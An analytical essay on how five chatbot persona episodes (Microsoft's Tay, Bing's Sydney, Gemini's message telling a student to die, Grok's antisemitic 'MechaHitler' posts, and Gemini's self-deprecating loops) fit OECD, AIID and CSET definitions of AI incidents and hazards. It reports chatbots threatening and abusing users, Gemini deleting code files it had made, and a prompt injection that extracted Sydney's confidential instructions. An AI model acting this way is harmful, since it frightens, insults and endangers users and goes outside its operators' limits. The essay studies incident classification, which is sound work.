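# Severity scores and incident-or-hazard status for chatbot persona episodes

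## What persona episodes are and how harm is recorded

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The company that runs it usually gives it a consistent manner, most often polite, helpful and a little bland, but chatbots sometimes depart from it. Chatbots from Microsoft, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have produced threats against their users, declarations of love, public praise of Adolf Hitler and long strings of insults aimed at themselves. These messages offended, frightened or embarrassed people. The published accounts contain no reports of bodily injury.

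Several organisations keep public records of AI failures, but persona episodes are hard to classify when a chatbot frightens or insults people and nobody is physically harmed. An editor could record such an episode as a harmful incident of low severity, record it as a sign of harm that has not yet happened, or leave it out. The choice matters because policymakers and researchers use these records to see which systems fail and how badly. They may overlook an event with a low score even if it reveals a fault that could do more damage later.

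### What counts as a persona episode

A persona episode is an event in which a chatbot's apparent character departs sharply from the one its operator presents, over several turns of a conversation or across many conversations. The word "apparent" limits the definition to how the text reads, whether or not anything like a character lies behind it. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) treated the best-known case as a kind of improvised theatre, which is compatible with calling it a persona episode.

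Ordinary errors fall outside the definition. For example, CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Google's AI once recommended eating "at least one small rock per day". The advice was false and possibly dangerous, but it came in the tool's normal helpful voice. Role-play at a user's request ought to fall outside too, but that line is hard to draw because users helped push the chatbot into the behavior in at least two of the cases below.

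### Five episodes

The oldest case is Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 that Microsoft launched on Twitter on a Wednesday in March 2016. In less than 24 hours, Twitter users had baited it into posting racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The posts were public, so anyone could see them. Microsoft took Tay offline within its first day, at first to make "adjustments". By Friday the company had withdrawn it for the foreseeable future, and its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as the BBC's *Tay* reported.

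Bing's "Sydney" is the most detailed case, because one of the people it alarmed published the whole exchange. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chat mode of its Bing search engine, built on technology from OpenAI, to a limited group of testers. The chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, became public after Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a prompt injection (typed text that overrides the operator's instructions) to extract it along with the chatbot's confidential directives. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) summarises the event.

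Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described a session of about two hours on the evening of 14 February. In the first hour he asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of the personality that people repress, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. After saying, in effect, that this was only an experiment, it listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed further, it said its shadow self would want to engineer a deadly virus, and a safety filter deleted the message. Roose had at least partly asked for the dark material up to this point. Then the chatbot introduced itself as Sydney and declared that it loved him. For much of the second hour it kept telling him that he did not love his wife, however often he changed the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice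 with links, then immediately returned to the subject of love. The second hour fits the definition much better than the first, since Roose was by then trying to stop the behaviour.

Roose, a technology columnist, had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots. He wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient but still had trouble sleeping.

Other testers received threats. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had posted the chatbot's rules on Twitter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 503* quotes the chatbot telling him that those rules were "more important than not harming you". He too had set out to test the system's limits, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023).

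Microsoft reacted calmly. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process". In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi defended the public release, saying that laboratory testing can find only some problems. Microsoft conceded in a post to testers, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". In a follow-up, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day.

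The third episode is a single message. In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the challenges facing ageing adults. During an otherwise ordinary exchange, Gemini produced a short paragraph addressed to him alone, which called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe and ended by asking him to die. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke the message, and told CBS News that it scared him for more than a day. His sister, sitting beside him, said she had not felt panic like that in a long time. Google called the output "non-sensical", acknowledged that it broke the company's policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

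On a strict reading, this is a borderline persona episode because it consists of one message rather than several turns. It belongs with the other test cases because it isolates the problem well: a named person had a documented fright, with no bodily injury and, by his account, no provocation.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Elon Musk announced a significant improvement to it, Grok began posting antisemitic replies. According to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025), it named Hitler as the man who would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively" and called itself "MechaHitler". *Incident 1146* in the AI Incident Database describes some of the posts as endorsing Holocaust-like violence in reply to messages about the Texas floods. X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation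 that campaigns against antisemitism, complained. Türkiye and Poland took action over offensive comments about politicians and religious beliefs. xAI deleted posts and temporarily restricted Grok to answering with images.

Late that Friday the company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The posts are harder to compare with the operator's intended character than in the other cases. xAI referred in its apology to "helpful and truthful responses", but Musk had launched Grok in 2023 as an edgy alternative to "politically correct" AI. The posts therefore differed from the advertised manner partly in degree, though the difference was still very large.

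The last episode is Gemini's self-deprecating loops. Between June and early August 2025, users reported sessions in which the chatbot got stuck on a task and produced one statement of self-loathing after another. In the most widely shared example, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's count. In a case from June, it also deleted the code files it had just created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*. This is the only material loss in the accounts of the five episodes, and it was small. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on X on 7 August that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Users' reactions ranged from amusement to unease.

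The OECD's *Google Sued After Gemini AI Chatbot Allegedly Encourages Suicide and Violent Acts* (2026) covers a case that falls outside this group. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges in a lawsuit that Gemini manipulated him into planning violent acts and encouraged his suicide. A death clearly counts as harm, but the family would have to prove that the chatbot caused it. In the five episodes, the chatbot plainly produced the words, and the difficulty is deciding whether their effect on people, such as offence or fright, amounts to harm.

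### Status, severity, likelihood and risk

Disagreements about such events often come from confusing four properties: status, severity, likelihood and risk. Suppose a tile slides off a roof and falls to the pavement. Status is the label the event is given. The householder may log an accident if the tile grazes a passer-by's arm, or a near miss if it lands a metre behind her. Severity is how bad the harm was, which is a scratch in the first case and nothing in the second. (The potential severity, meaning how bad the outcome could credibly have been, is a fractured skull in both.) Likelihood is how often one should expect a tile from this roof to hit somebody. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with how severe that harm would be. Risk is a property of the roof, so it is the same whether this tile scratches someone or misses. A householder who sees only a scratch in the log and concludes that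 the roof is sound has mistaken severity for risk.

The people who reacted to the five episodes were often talking about different items on this list. Microsoft made a claim about likelihood when it assured testers that the odd replies took a lot of prompting and that most of them would never see any. Roose's lost sleep is evidence of severity. The Reddy siblings told CBS News that the same message might have pushed someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm over the edge. That is a claim about potential severity, and Google's description of the message as "non-sensical" does not address it. These claims could all be true, but none of them settles an event's status, which depends on what the keeper of the record has decided to count.

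### Who keeps the records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, defines an "AI incident" as, roughly, an event in which an AI system leads to one of a list of harms, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to one. It also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which began its first phase in 2023 and uses language models to label events in the news. The monitor uses press reports because many other incidents never become public, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, and the OECD accepts that the press probably captures only a small subset. AIM entries carry a notice that they do not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so saying "the OECD classified this as an incident" is usually too strong.

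The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an edited public archive of alleged AI harms and near harms. The public submits reports, and a non-profit group, the Responsible AI Collaborative, reviews them and maintains the archive. It has entries for all five episodes. Sydney has two entries, one for the threats and one for Roose's conversation (*Incident 477*). Tay is Incident 6, with 28 reports attached, including Microsoft's own apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The Reddy message is *Incident 845*, and the self-deprecating loops are *Incident 1173*. The entries for the four later episodes compare as follows.

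| Entry | Alleged harmed parties | Reports | Machine-assigned risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 503 (Sydney's threats) | Microsoft, OpenAI, Marvin von Hagen, Seth Lazar, Bing Chat users | 7 | Exposure to toxic content |
| Incident 845 ("please die") | Vidhay Reddy, Gemini users | 2 | Exposure to toxic content |
| Incident 1146 (Grok) | X users, the Jewish community, the general public | 34 | Exposure to toxic content |
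| Incident 1173 (Gemini loops) | Gemini users | 3 | Lack of capability or robustness |

Every entry lists a harmed party, even the one about a chatbot that insulted only itself, so the editors evidently do not require an injury. The Sydney entry lists the two companies that built the system among the alleged victims. Report counts follow press interest, so they are a poor measure of how badly anyone was harmed. The message to Reddy has the fewest reports, though it has the most direct testimony of fright from an ordinary user. The risk categories sort events by the kind of problem, not by severity, so a death threat to one person and a day of public Nazi rhetoric are in the same class.

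The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* provides severity scores for 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and scores the harm in each incident. The ratings are based on a taxonomy of AI harms by type from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The initiative has spot-checked the results and corrected misclassifications, but it has not completed a systematic validation study, and it asks readers to treat the patterns in the data as indicative.

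## When offence, fright and embarrassment count as an AI incident

Harm has to be found before its severity can be scored. In persona episodes, that finding depends on whether offence, fright and embarrassment count as harm. The OECD, the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have published different answers.

### The OECD's definition

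Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's wording. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four classes of harm:

- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
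- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

Experts and government delegates deliberated for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, and the published definition is still labelled "draft".

Perset and Aranda's notes to the definition cover frightened users and insulted minorities, for whom the list of harms alone seems to have little room. They put psychological harm and harm to mental health under health. They put hate speech, misinformation and damage to an individual's reputation under rights, "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights". Damage to an organisation's reputation goes under property, along with financial loss. The notes also extend "use" to misuse, whether intentional or not, so the fact that Twitter users baited Microsoft's Tay does not exclude it from the definition. A "group of people" can be a community whose members share a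 characteristic, so the harm need not fall on a particular person.

The definition of a serious AI incident has the same structure but a higher threshold. It requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda do not specify how much harm counts as serious, because they regard that judgement as highly dependent on context, and they leave each jurisdiction free to make it differently. They also accept that small incidents may add up to a serious one.

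That freedom can change how a chatbot episode is classified. In the March 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, which Perset and Aranda reprint for comparison, any infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights makes an event a serious incident. The OECD wording requires the breach itself to be serious. Hate speech that infringed such a duty in a minor way would therefore be a serious incident under the EU wording but an ordinary incident under the OECD wording.

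The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide, which his father blames on Gemini, illustrates the upper category. Angelo (2026) reported in *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* that Gemini allegedly urged him to carry out a "mass casualty event" near Miami International Airport. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists Gavalas, his family and members of the public near the airport as harmed parties. If the allegation is true, the death makes this a serious AI incident. Sydney also professed love to Roose, who lost some sleep. The OECD's categories separate the two events by their outcomes, however similar the messages were.

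### The claim that persona episodes cause no real harm

The case against counting persona episodes as incidents is short:

- An event is an AI incident only if an AI system causes real harm.
- Persona episodes cause offence, fright and embarrassment, and almost nothing else.
- Offence, fright and embarrassment are not real harm.
- Therefore persona episodes are not AI incidents.

The conclusion follows only if "real harm" means the same thing throughout. If it means bodily injury or material loss, the opening premise is false of the OECD definition. That usage has precedent. Perset and Aranda observe that standards and regulations generally tie actual harm to physical injury or to damage to health, property or the environment, but their own notes go beyond these harms.

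If "real harm" instead means harm of a kind on the OECD's list, the opening premise is true by definition, and the argument depends on the claim that offence, fright and embarrassment are not on the list. That claim needs separate support for each, because each belongs to a different class and faces a different obstacle to being counted there.

It is nearly true that the episodes cause only offence, fright and embarrassment. The exceptions are the code files that Gemini deleted in one of its self-deprecating loops and the damage to the companies, which in Tay's case included withdrawing the product. Causation is also less contentious here than in the Gavalas lawsuit. CSET and AIID word the test slightly differently, but both versions depend on whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's behaviour. Gemini wrote the message that frightened Vidhay Reddy, so his fright would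 not have happened without it.

### Fright as harm to health

The OECD's definition of an ordinary AI incident sets no minimum amount of harm. Only its definition of a serious incident uses the word "serious", which implies that even slight harm to health can count. This does not mean that every unpleasant feeling is harm to health. A horror film frightens its audience, but people would not normally say that it damaged their health.

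The clause could cover any marked and unwanted distress. Perset and Aranda lend support to this reading by mentioning psychological harms separately from harms to mental health, as though psychological harms included more than illness. But the clause could also be read more strictly, since both kinds of harm still fall under "health", and a person's health suffers only if something stops working as it should, such as sleep, concentration or the ability to go to work.

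On the generous reading, the message to Reddy did a small harm to his health, because it frightened him for more than a day. On the strict reading it may not have, because he told CBS News that he was deeply shaken but described no impairment. Roose, a columnist, did describe one, since he had trouble sleeping after a two-hour experiment. The strict reading may therefore cover his case but exclude that of Reddy, a student who received an unprovoked demand that he die. That is a reason to prefer the generous reading, provided that the distress outlasts the conversation.

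*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the rules that CSET's annotators apply to AIID incidents. Under these rules, any bodily injury counts as harm, even scraped skin. By analogy, a day of fear could reasonably count as mental harm.

But a graze is much easier to confirm, and CSET based its framework on this difference. Hoffmann and Frase call harm tangible if it is material, so that a third party can observe it, verify it afterwards and say definitely whether it happened. This is usually injury, financial loss or property damage. Intangible harm generally cannot be observed directly, although its effects may be. Their examples include psychological harm, pain and suffering, and damage to a company's reputation. They imagine a child who watches a violent video and cries. An onlooker can see the video and the tears but not the harm, which could occur even if the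 child never cried.

The framework grew out of CSET's year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience for the fans, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which is a harm.

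CSET's taxonomy for AIID covers only some intangible harms. Annotators record detrimental content (such as misinformation and hate speech), differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, human rights or democratic norms. They do not record psychological harm. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that it is relevant and may add it later. They chose the other kinds partly because these come up often and annotators can judge them with reasonable certainty.

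CSET's annotations have no category for frightened users, so a researcher who used them to count such users would find none. More generally, the AI Incident Database (AIID) includes incidents that do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector met the definition. The other 23 were not necessarily harmless, because they may have failed for other reasons, such as the system not being AI by CSET's standard.

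### Offence without a breach of rights

A chatbot that merely offends or disgusts people has probably not caused an incident under the rights class. The phrase "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights" reads more naturally as a condition, so that hate speech counts only when it breaches a fundamental right or a law that protects one. The phrase could also be a description, meaning that hate speech always breaches somebody's rights. The result also depends on the country, because a post that is unlawful in one place may be protected speech in another.

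An episode can also count as an incident under class (d), since harm to communities requires no breach of rights. Both routes appear in the OECD's news monitor, where language models write the explanations. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) bases the incident label on the chatbot spreading hate speech and inciting violence, and includes human rights, psychological harm and reputational harm among the harm types. An explanation in the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025) instead treats the earlier antisemitic posts as direct harm to communities.

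If every offensive post counted as harm to a community, the condition in the rights class would have no effect, because hate speech that failed it could still qualify under communities. Harm to a community therefore has to mean more than offence, for example fear among its members or encouragement to attack them. Grok's posts are the clearest case, because some of them endorsed violence modelled on the Holocaust. Tay's public praise of Hitler comes close to meeting this standard. Sydney told Roose that he did not love his wife, which was offensive but involved no community and no obvious right.

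### Embarrassment and the vendor's easier route

Oddly, the OECD's treatment of reputation may make it easier for Google to qualify as a victim than for Reddy, whom its chatbot told to die. Damage to an organisation's reputation counts as harm to property, so the bad publicity Google suffered over the message could qualify without any breach of rights or effect on health. Reddy has to show that his fright amounted to harm to health.

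The event's status would then also depend on publicity. If Reddy had closed the window and told nobody, he would have been just as frightened, but Google's reputation would not have been harmed.

The best reply is that the OECD's notes classify harms without lowering the standard for what counts as harm. Embarrassment may or may not amount to reputational damage, much as fright may or may not amount to psychological harm. To claim harm, a company would have to point to something like lost customers, a withdrawn product or a fall in its market value, and a few days of mocking headlines would not be enough. On this view, Google and Reddy face similar tests, and Reddy may have the better case.

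The reply removes much of the oddity, but an individual whose reputation suffers must still connect the damage to a breach of fundamental rights, while an organisation need not. The argument that companies can put figures on their losses is a weak reason for this difference. Perset and Aranda themselves use reputational harm as their example of something hard to quantify, and CSET classes damage to a company's reputation as intangible, alongside psychological harm.

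Editors at the AI Incident Database have mostly avoided deciding whether a vendor's embarrassment counts as harm by leaving the vendor out of the list of alleged victims. *Incident 6*, for example, lists only Twitter users as allegedly harmed by Tay. The entry on Sydney's threats does include the vendor.

Researchers at the AI testing company Giskard took the opposite approach and looked only at harm to the organisation that deploys the chatbot. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID and other sources by hand. They kept a case if it met these conditions:

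- the system took text and produced text;
- there was credible evidence of the exchange, such as a plausible screenshot or confirmation by a reliable news organisation;
- the exact conversation, or a significant part of it, was public;
- the failure could harm the deployer's reputation, legal position or finances, however slightly.

This left 68 real conversations. The team then wrote a version of each with the misbehaviour removed, bringing the dataset to 136 examples.

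Le Jeune and colleagues assigned each incident to a single category, based on its most critical consequence for the business. The main harm was reputational damage in 87 per cent of incidents, legal liability in a little over 10 per cent, and financial loss in only two cases. In the larger of those two, the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by $100 billion after a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error. In about a fifth of the reputational cases, the deployer suffered severe consequences, often including the withdrawal of the system, as with Tay. Of all the incidents, 69 per cent led to no operational change.

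The 87 per cent figure cannot show that chatbot failures mostly embarrass companies, because the team deliberately excluded wider social harms and drew only on publicly reported failures. Press coverage of a failure is almost bound to do some damage to the deployer's reputation. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the result, and they warn against using a set of 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

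Their list of hazards is more useful for persona episodes. One of its ten categories, "unsettling interaction", covers overly emotional, erratic, aggressive or excessively personal replies that leave users uneasy or distressed, which is a fair description of Sydney. Although the category mentions users' distress, the researchers rate the harm to the deployer. On their scale, negative coverage in major international media is enough for the highest level of harm, while a user's complaint that the deployer doesn't respond to gets the lowest, however badly the interaction affected the user.

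### AIID's limit: ordinary friction

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) supplies the lower limit that the OECD definition lacks. Version 2, dated 1 October 2026, defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" lowers the standard of evidence, since editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. The harms include psychological harm and reputational injury, and the definition sets no condition about fundamental rights.

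The harm must also amount to more than "ordinary friction". A user's annoyance, a product's failure to answer or a service outage is not enough by itself, but a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to somebody's reputation may be. Atherton and McGregor want editors to look for a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself. They presume that general criticism of a product, routine inconvenience and errors that never leave testing don't qualify, though an editor can still admit such a case if it contains a concrete harmful event. A large number of complaints is not enough either, since thousands of people can complain about an outage that harmed nobody.

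The guide does not treat a chatbot reply as an incident just because it is false or offensive. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for further features: reliance on the answer, repeated harmful interaction, disclosure of private information, unauthorised action, a material procedural burden, psychological injury, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm.

Repeated harmful interaction describes Roose's second hour with Sydney well. Automatic filters can easily miss such a pattern. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on their 68 harmful conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 8. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, flagged 61 when given the whole conversation and a description of the hazards, but it also flagged 5 of the corrected versions. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to systems that cannot follow a conversation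 over several turns.

The message to Reddy was a single reply in an otherwise ordinary session, so to count as an incident it probably has to qualify as psychological injury. Atherton and McGregor do not specify how long or how intense the distress must be, and an editor could reasonably hesitate. Still, "ordinary friction" describes the message poorly, because their examples of friction are failures to deliver what the user wanted, whereas Reddy wanted help with homework and received a personal attack.

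AIID's existing entries on persona episodes are only weak evidence of how editors would classify such events now, because they predate version 2 of the guide, whose rules apply by default only to new and actively revised records. But Atherton and McGregor present version 2 as a fuller account of existing editorial practice. Atherton also edited the entries on Grok and on the message to Reddy, so he probably did not write a rule that he thought would exclude them.

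### The five episodes under the three tests

The verdicts below are the author's application of the published wording. None of the three organisations has issued them.

| Episode | Definition in Perset and Aranda | Guide by Atherton and McGregor | CSET taxonomy in Hoffmann and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident: hate speech or harm to communities | Incident: repeated abuse of a group in public | Harm: detrimental content |
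| Sydney | Probable incident: slight harm to Roose's health | Incident: repeated harmful interaction | Unclear: no category for distress; threats might be detrimental content |
| Message to Reddy | Probable incident: fear lasting more than a day | Probable incident: psychological injury | Unclear, for the same reason as Sydney |
| Grok | Incident: hate speech and endorsement of violence | Incident: repeated abuse of a group in public | Harm: detrimental content |
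| Gemini loops | Not an incident, except perhaps for the deleted files | Ordinary friction, except perhaps for the deleted files | No harm, unless the files had monetary value |

The verdicts on Tay and Grok are the most secure, because each case can qualify under the OECD definition in two ways and CSET lists hate speech as a kind of detrimental content. Someone who insists that every incident must involve a breach of rights could still object that nobody has identified a law that Tay broke.

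Whether the Sydney episode and the message to Reddy count as incidents depends on how one reads "harm to health". A strict reader would count Roose's bad night as harm, perhaps reluctantly, but might not count Reddy's fear. The message to Reddy could still count as an incident because of the bad publicity for Google, but only if that publicity did the company measurable damage.

Users' amusement or unease at Gemini's self-reproach is not harm on any of the three tests, so whether the loops count as an incident depends on the files Gemini deleted. Those files could count as property under the OECD definition, and Atherton and McGregor give file deletion as an example of the consequential authority that an AI agent can exercise. But Gemini had only just created the files, so the user probably lost little beyond time. The loss also has little to do with persona, because a polite chatbot that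 deleted the same files would have caused it too.

None of the five episodes is clearly a serious AI incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to health, and the damage to property was slight. The Grok episode comes closest, because its posts might be a serious violation of human rights. The OECD leaves that judgement to each jurisdiction, so a country with strict hate-speech laws could class the posts as a serious incident while another finds no violation.

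## When an episode without harm counts as a hazard or near miss

Apart from the deleted files, Gemini's self-deprecating loops caused none of the harms on the OECD's list, so they are probably not AI incidents. They may still belong in the records, because the OECD, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all have a category for events that caused no harm but might have, or still might. The categories have different names and criteria.

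### What the OECD means by a hazard

Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an AI incident, meaning any of the four classes of harm. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. As with serious incidents, each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means.

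Near misses, which Perset and Aranda describe as events that could have led to an AI incident, also count as hazards. The OECD's expert group at first ranked near misses between hazards and incidents, but merged them with hazards because it had no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. As a result, someone who sees the label "hazard" on a record cannot tell whether a person narrowly escaped harm or might be harmed in the future.

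The definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events. According to Perset and Aranda's notes, hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and may be present at any stage of its life. Poor training data, for example, could be a hazard before anyone has used the system.

If training has left a model inclined to turn hostile in long conversations, that inclination exists before any user triggers it and remains after the conversation ends. The hazard is then the model's lasting disposition, and the hostile message is evidence of it. On this reading, Microsoft's limit of five turns per session reduced the hazard by changing Sydney's operating context, whether or not the company also changed the model.

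Some episodes don't reveal a lasting disposition. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a software update. If so, the disposition may have disappeared when the company removed the update. But the process that allowed the update to be released could itself be a hazard.

### The missing test for "plausibly"

The OECD's definition of a hazard sets no minimum probability of harm, although Perset and Aranda describe potential harm as a risk. The definition of a serious hazard uses the same word, "plausibly", so the harm must be worse but need not be more likely. In an earlier discussion, the OECD suggested reserving "serious hazard" for cases with a high probability of a serious incident, but the published definition does not include that condition.

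California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, is more specific. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), one kind of "critical safety incident" under the law requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Sydney's declarations of love would not qualify, because they were not an attempt to deceive Microsoft.

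For "plausibly" to be usable, anyone who calls an episode a hazard would have to name a harm on the OECD's list, say who would suffer it, set out the steps that lead to it and give some evidence for each step. The OECD has not adopted this test, but without something like it, two careful people could label the same episode differently and neither would be wrong.

### Three routes from an episode to harm

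A harmless persona episode could lead to harm by at least three routes, which need different evidence.

The same words might reach somebody more vulnerable. The Reddy siblings feared that Gemini's message could reach a person already thinking of self-harm. This route to harm requires only that the chatbot might produce such a message again, even if it has no lasting hostility. Showing that the route is plausible would require evidence that the message can recur, that people in crisis use the product, and that words of this kind make them worse.

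A large number of users makes the first two steps easier to establish. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month and tells the user to die in one of every ten million. Ten people a month would receive the message. If one in fifty of them were thinking of self-harm, the message would reach such a person about once every five months. These figures are invented, and the effect of the words would still need separate evidence. Even if a court accepted the Gavalas family's account in their lawsuit, it would be weak evidence about the effect of a single hostile paragraph, because the case concerns a man who believed he and Gemini were in love.

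Smaller hazards might also accumulate into a serious one, as Perset and Aranda write. The harm might build up in one person, such as a lonely user whom a chatbot belittles every evening for a year, or across the public, if thousands of antisemitic posts made threats against Jews seem normal. Showing this would require evidence that harm grows with exposure, for example that heavily exposed users fare worse than similar users who saw little of the material.

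A large number of harmless episodes would not be enough to establish a hazard. If one self-deprecating loop does no harm, a thousand loops, each seen by a different person, probably do none either, though they show that the fault is common.

Existing records are poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up across many events. The severity scale used by the MIT AI Risk Initiative rates incidents individually, so it misses such diffuse harms. Atherton and McGregor exclude studies from AIID's incident records if they report a pattern without identifiable events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many.

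*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to rules under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, for adding together related incidents that share a root cause. An AI tracker could do the same for persona episodes if it knew their root causes. But Hoffmann and Frase observe that technology developers rarely publish how they built their systems, so an outsider would often have to guess the cause.

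Finally, the same disposition might appear in a system that can do more. Sydney threatened Marvin von Hagen, but as a search engine's chat mode it could do little besides search and write. An equally hostile program with access to email, bank accounts or a company's code might be able to carry out a threat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes system factors, which are design and development choices that contribute to hazards, from contextual factors, such as the tools available to an agent. A developer can therefore make a system more dangerous by giving it new tools, even if the system factors stay the same.

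This route needs evidence that the behaviour recurs under similar conditions, that it persists in the version with tools, and that the system's actions match the tone of its text. Alarming text does not always lead to alarming actions. Sydney, for example, gave Roose sensible advice about garden rakes in the middle of its declarations of love. Gemini did delete files during one of its loops, but that does not show that the self-reproach caused the deletion. Atherton and McGregor also caution editors that access to tools is not enough to make something an "AI agent system", and that a marketing label does not replace evidence of what the system did.

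### Would almost any odd output be a hazard?

If an output counted as a hazard whenever someone could imagine it leading to harm, nearly everything a chatbot writes would be a hazard, and the label would be useless for sorting events. For example, if a chatbot started calling its users "Captain", a confused man might take this as a commission, put to sea in a rowing boat and drown.

Requiring evidence for each step rules out the rowing boat example, since there is no reason to think the word leads people to go to sea. There is some evidence that a message telling a user to die could frighten other people, because such a message has already frightened Reddy. That is enough for an ordinary hazard if lasting fright counts as harm to health.

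The objection still has some force. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, even very unlikely reactions will happen to somebody, and many mundane errors also pass the test. A chatbot that occasionally gives the wrong dose of a common medicine is plainly a hazard, and probably a more urgent one than most persona episodes. The word "hazard" by itself should therefore not cause much alarm. Readers need to know how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and "serious" describes only the severity.

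Hazards have not overwhelmed the OECD's news monitor, AIM. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. This is weak evidence against the objection because AIM relies on the press, and journalists rarely write about harmless oddities.

### AIID's rule for near harm

Atherton and McGregor's guide for AIID editors sets the threshold much closer to actual harm. An event counts as near harm if the AI system contributed to a sequence that could easily have ended with somebody or something harmed, and a factor outside the system stopped it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't count as such a factor.

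In their examples, it is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. When a bank employee stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam from transferring money, the event qualifies as long as somebody has documented both the chain of events and the intervention.

AIID's rule on safeguards keeps the database from becoming unmanageable, since safety filters may block a great many unwanted messages. But the rule also excludes some informative events. When Sydney wrote that its shadow self would want to engineer a deadly virus, a safety filter deleted the message. Under the rule this was not near harm, because the filter was part of the product and nobody was about to make a virus anyway. The deleted message was still some evidence of what the model would write if the filter failed.

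The guide's standard is a little looser for security cases. An attempted exploit can count as near harm if a real target entered a documented chain of events and an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance prevented the damage. The failed step could be the attacker's own mistake, so nobody has to intervene. Atherton and McGregor still warn editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm.

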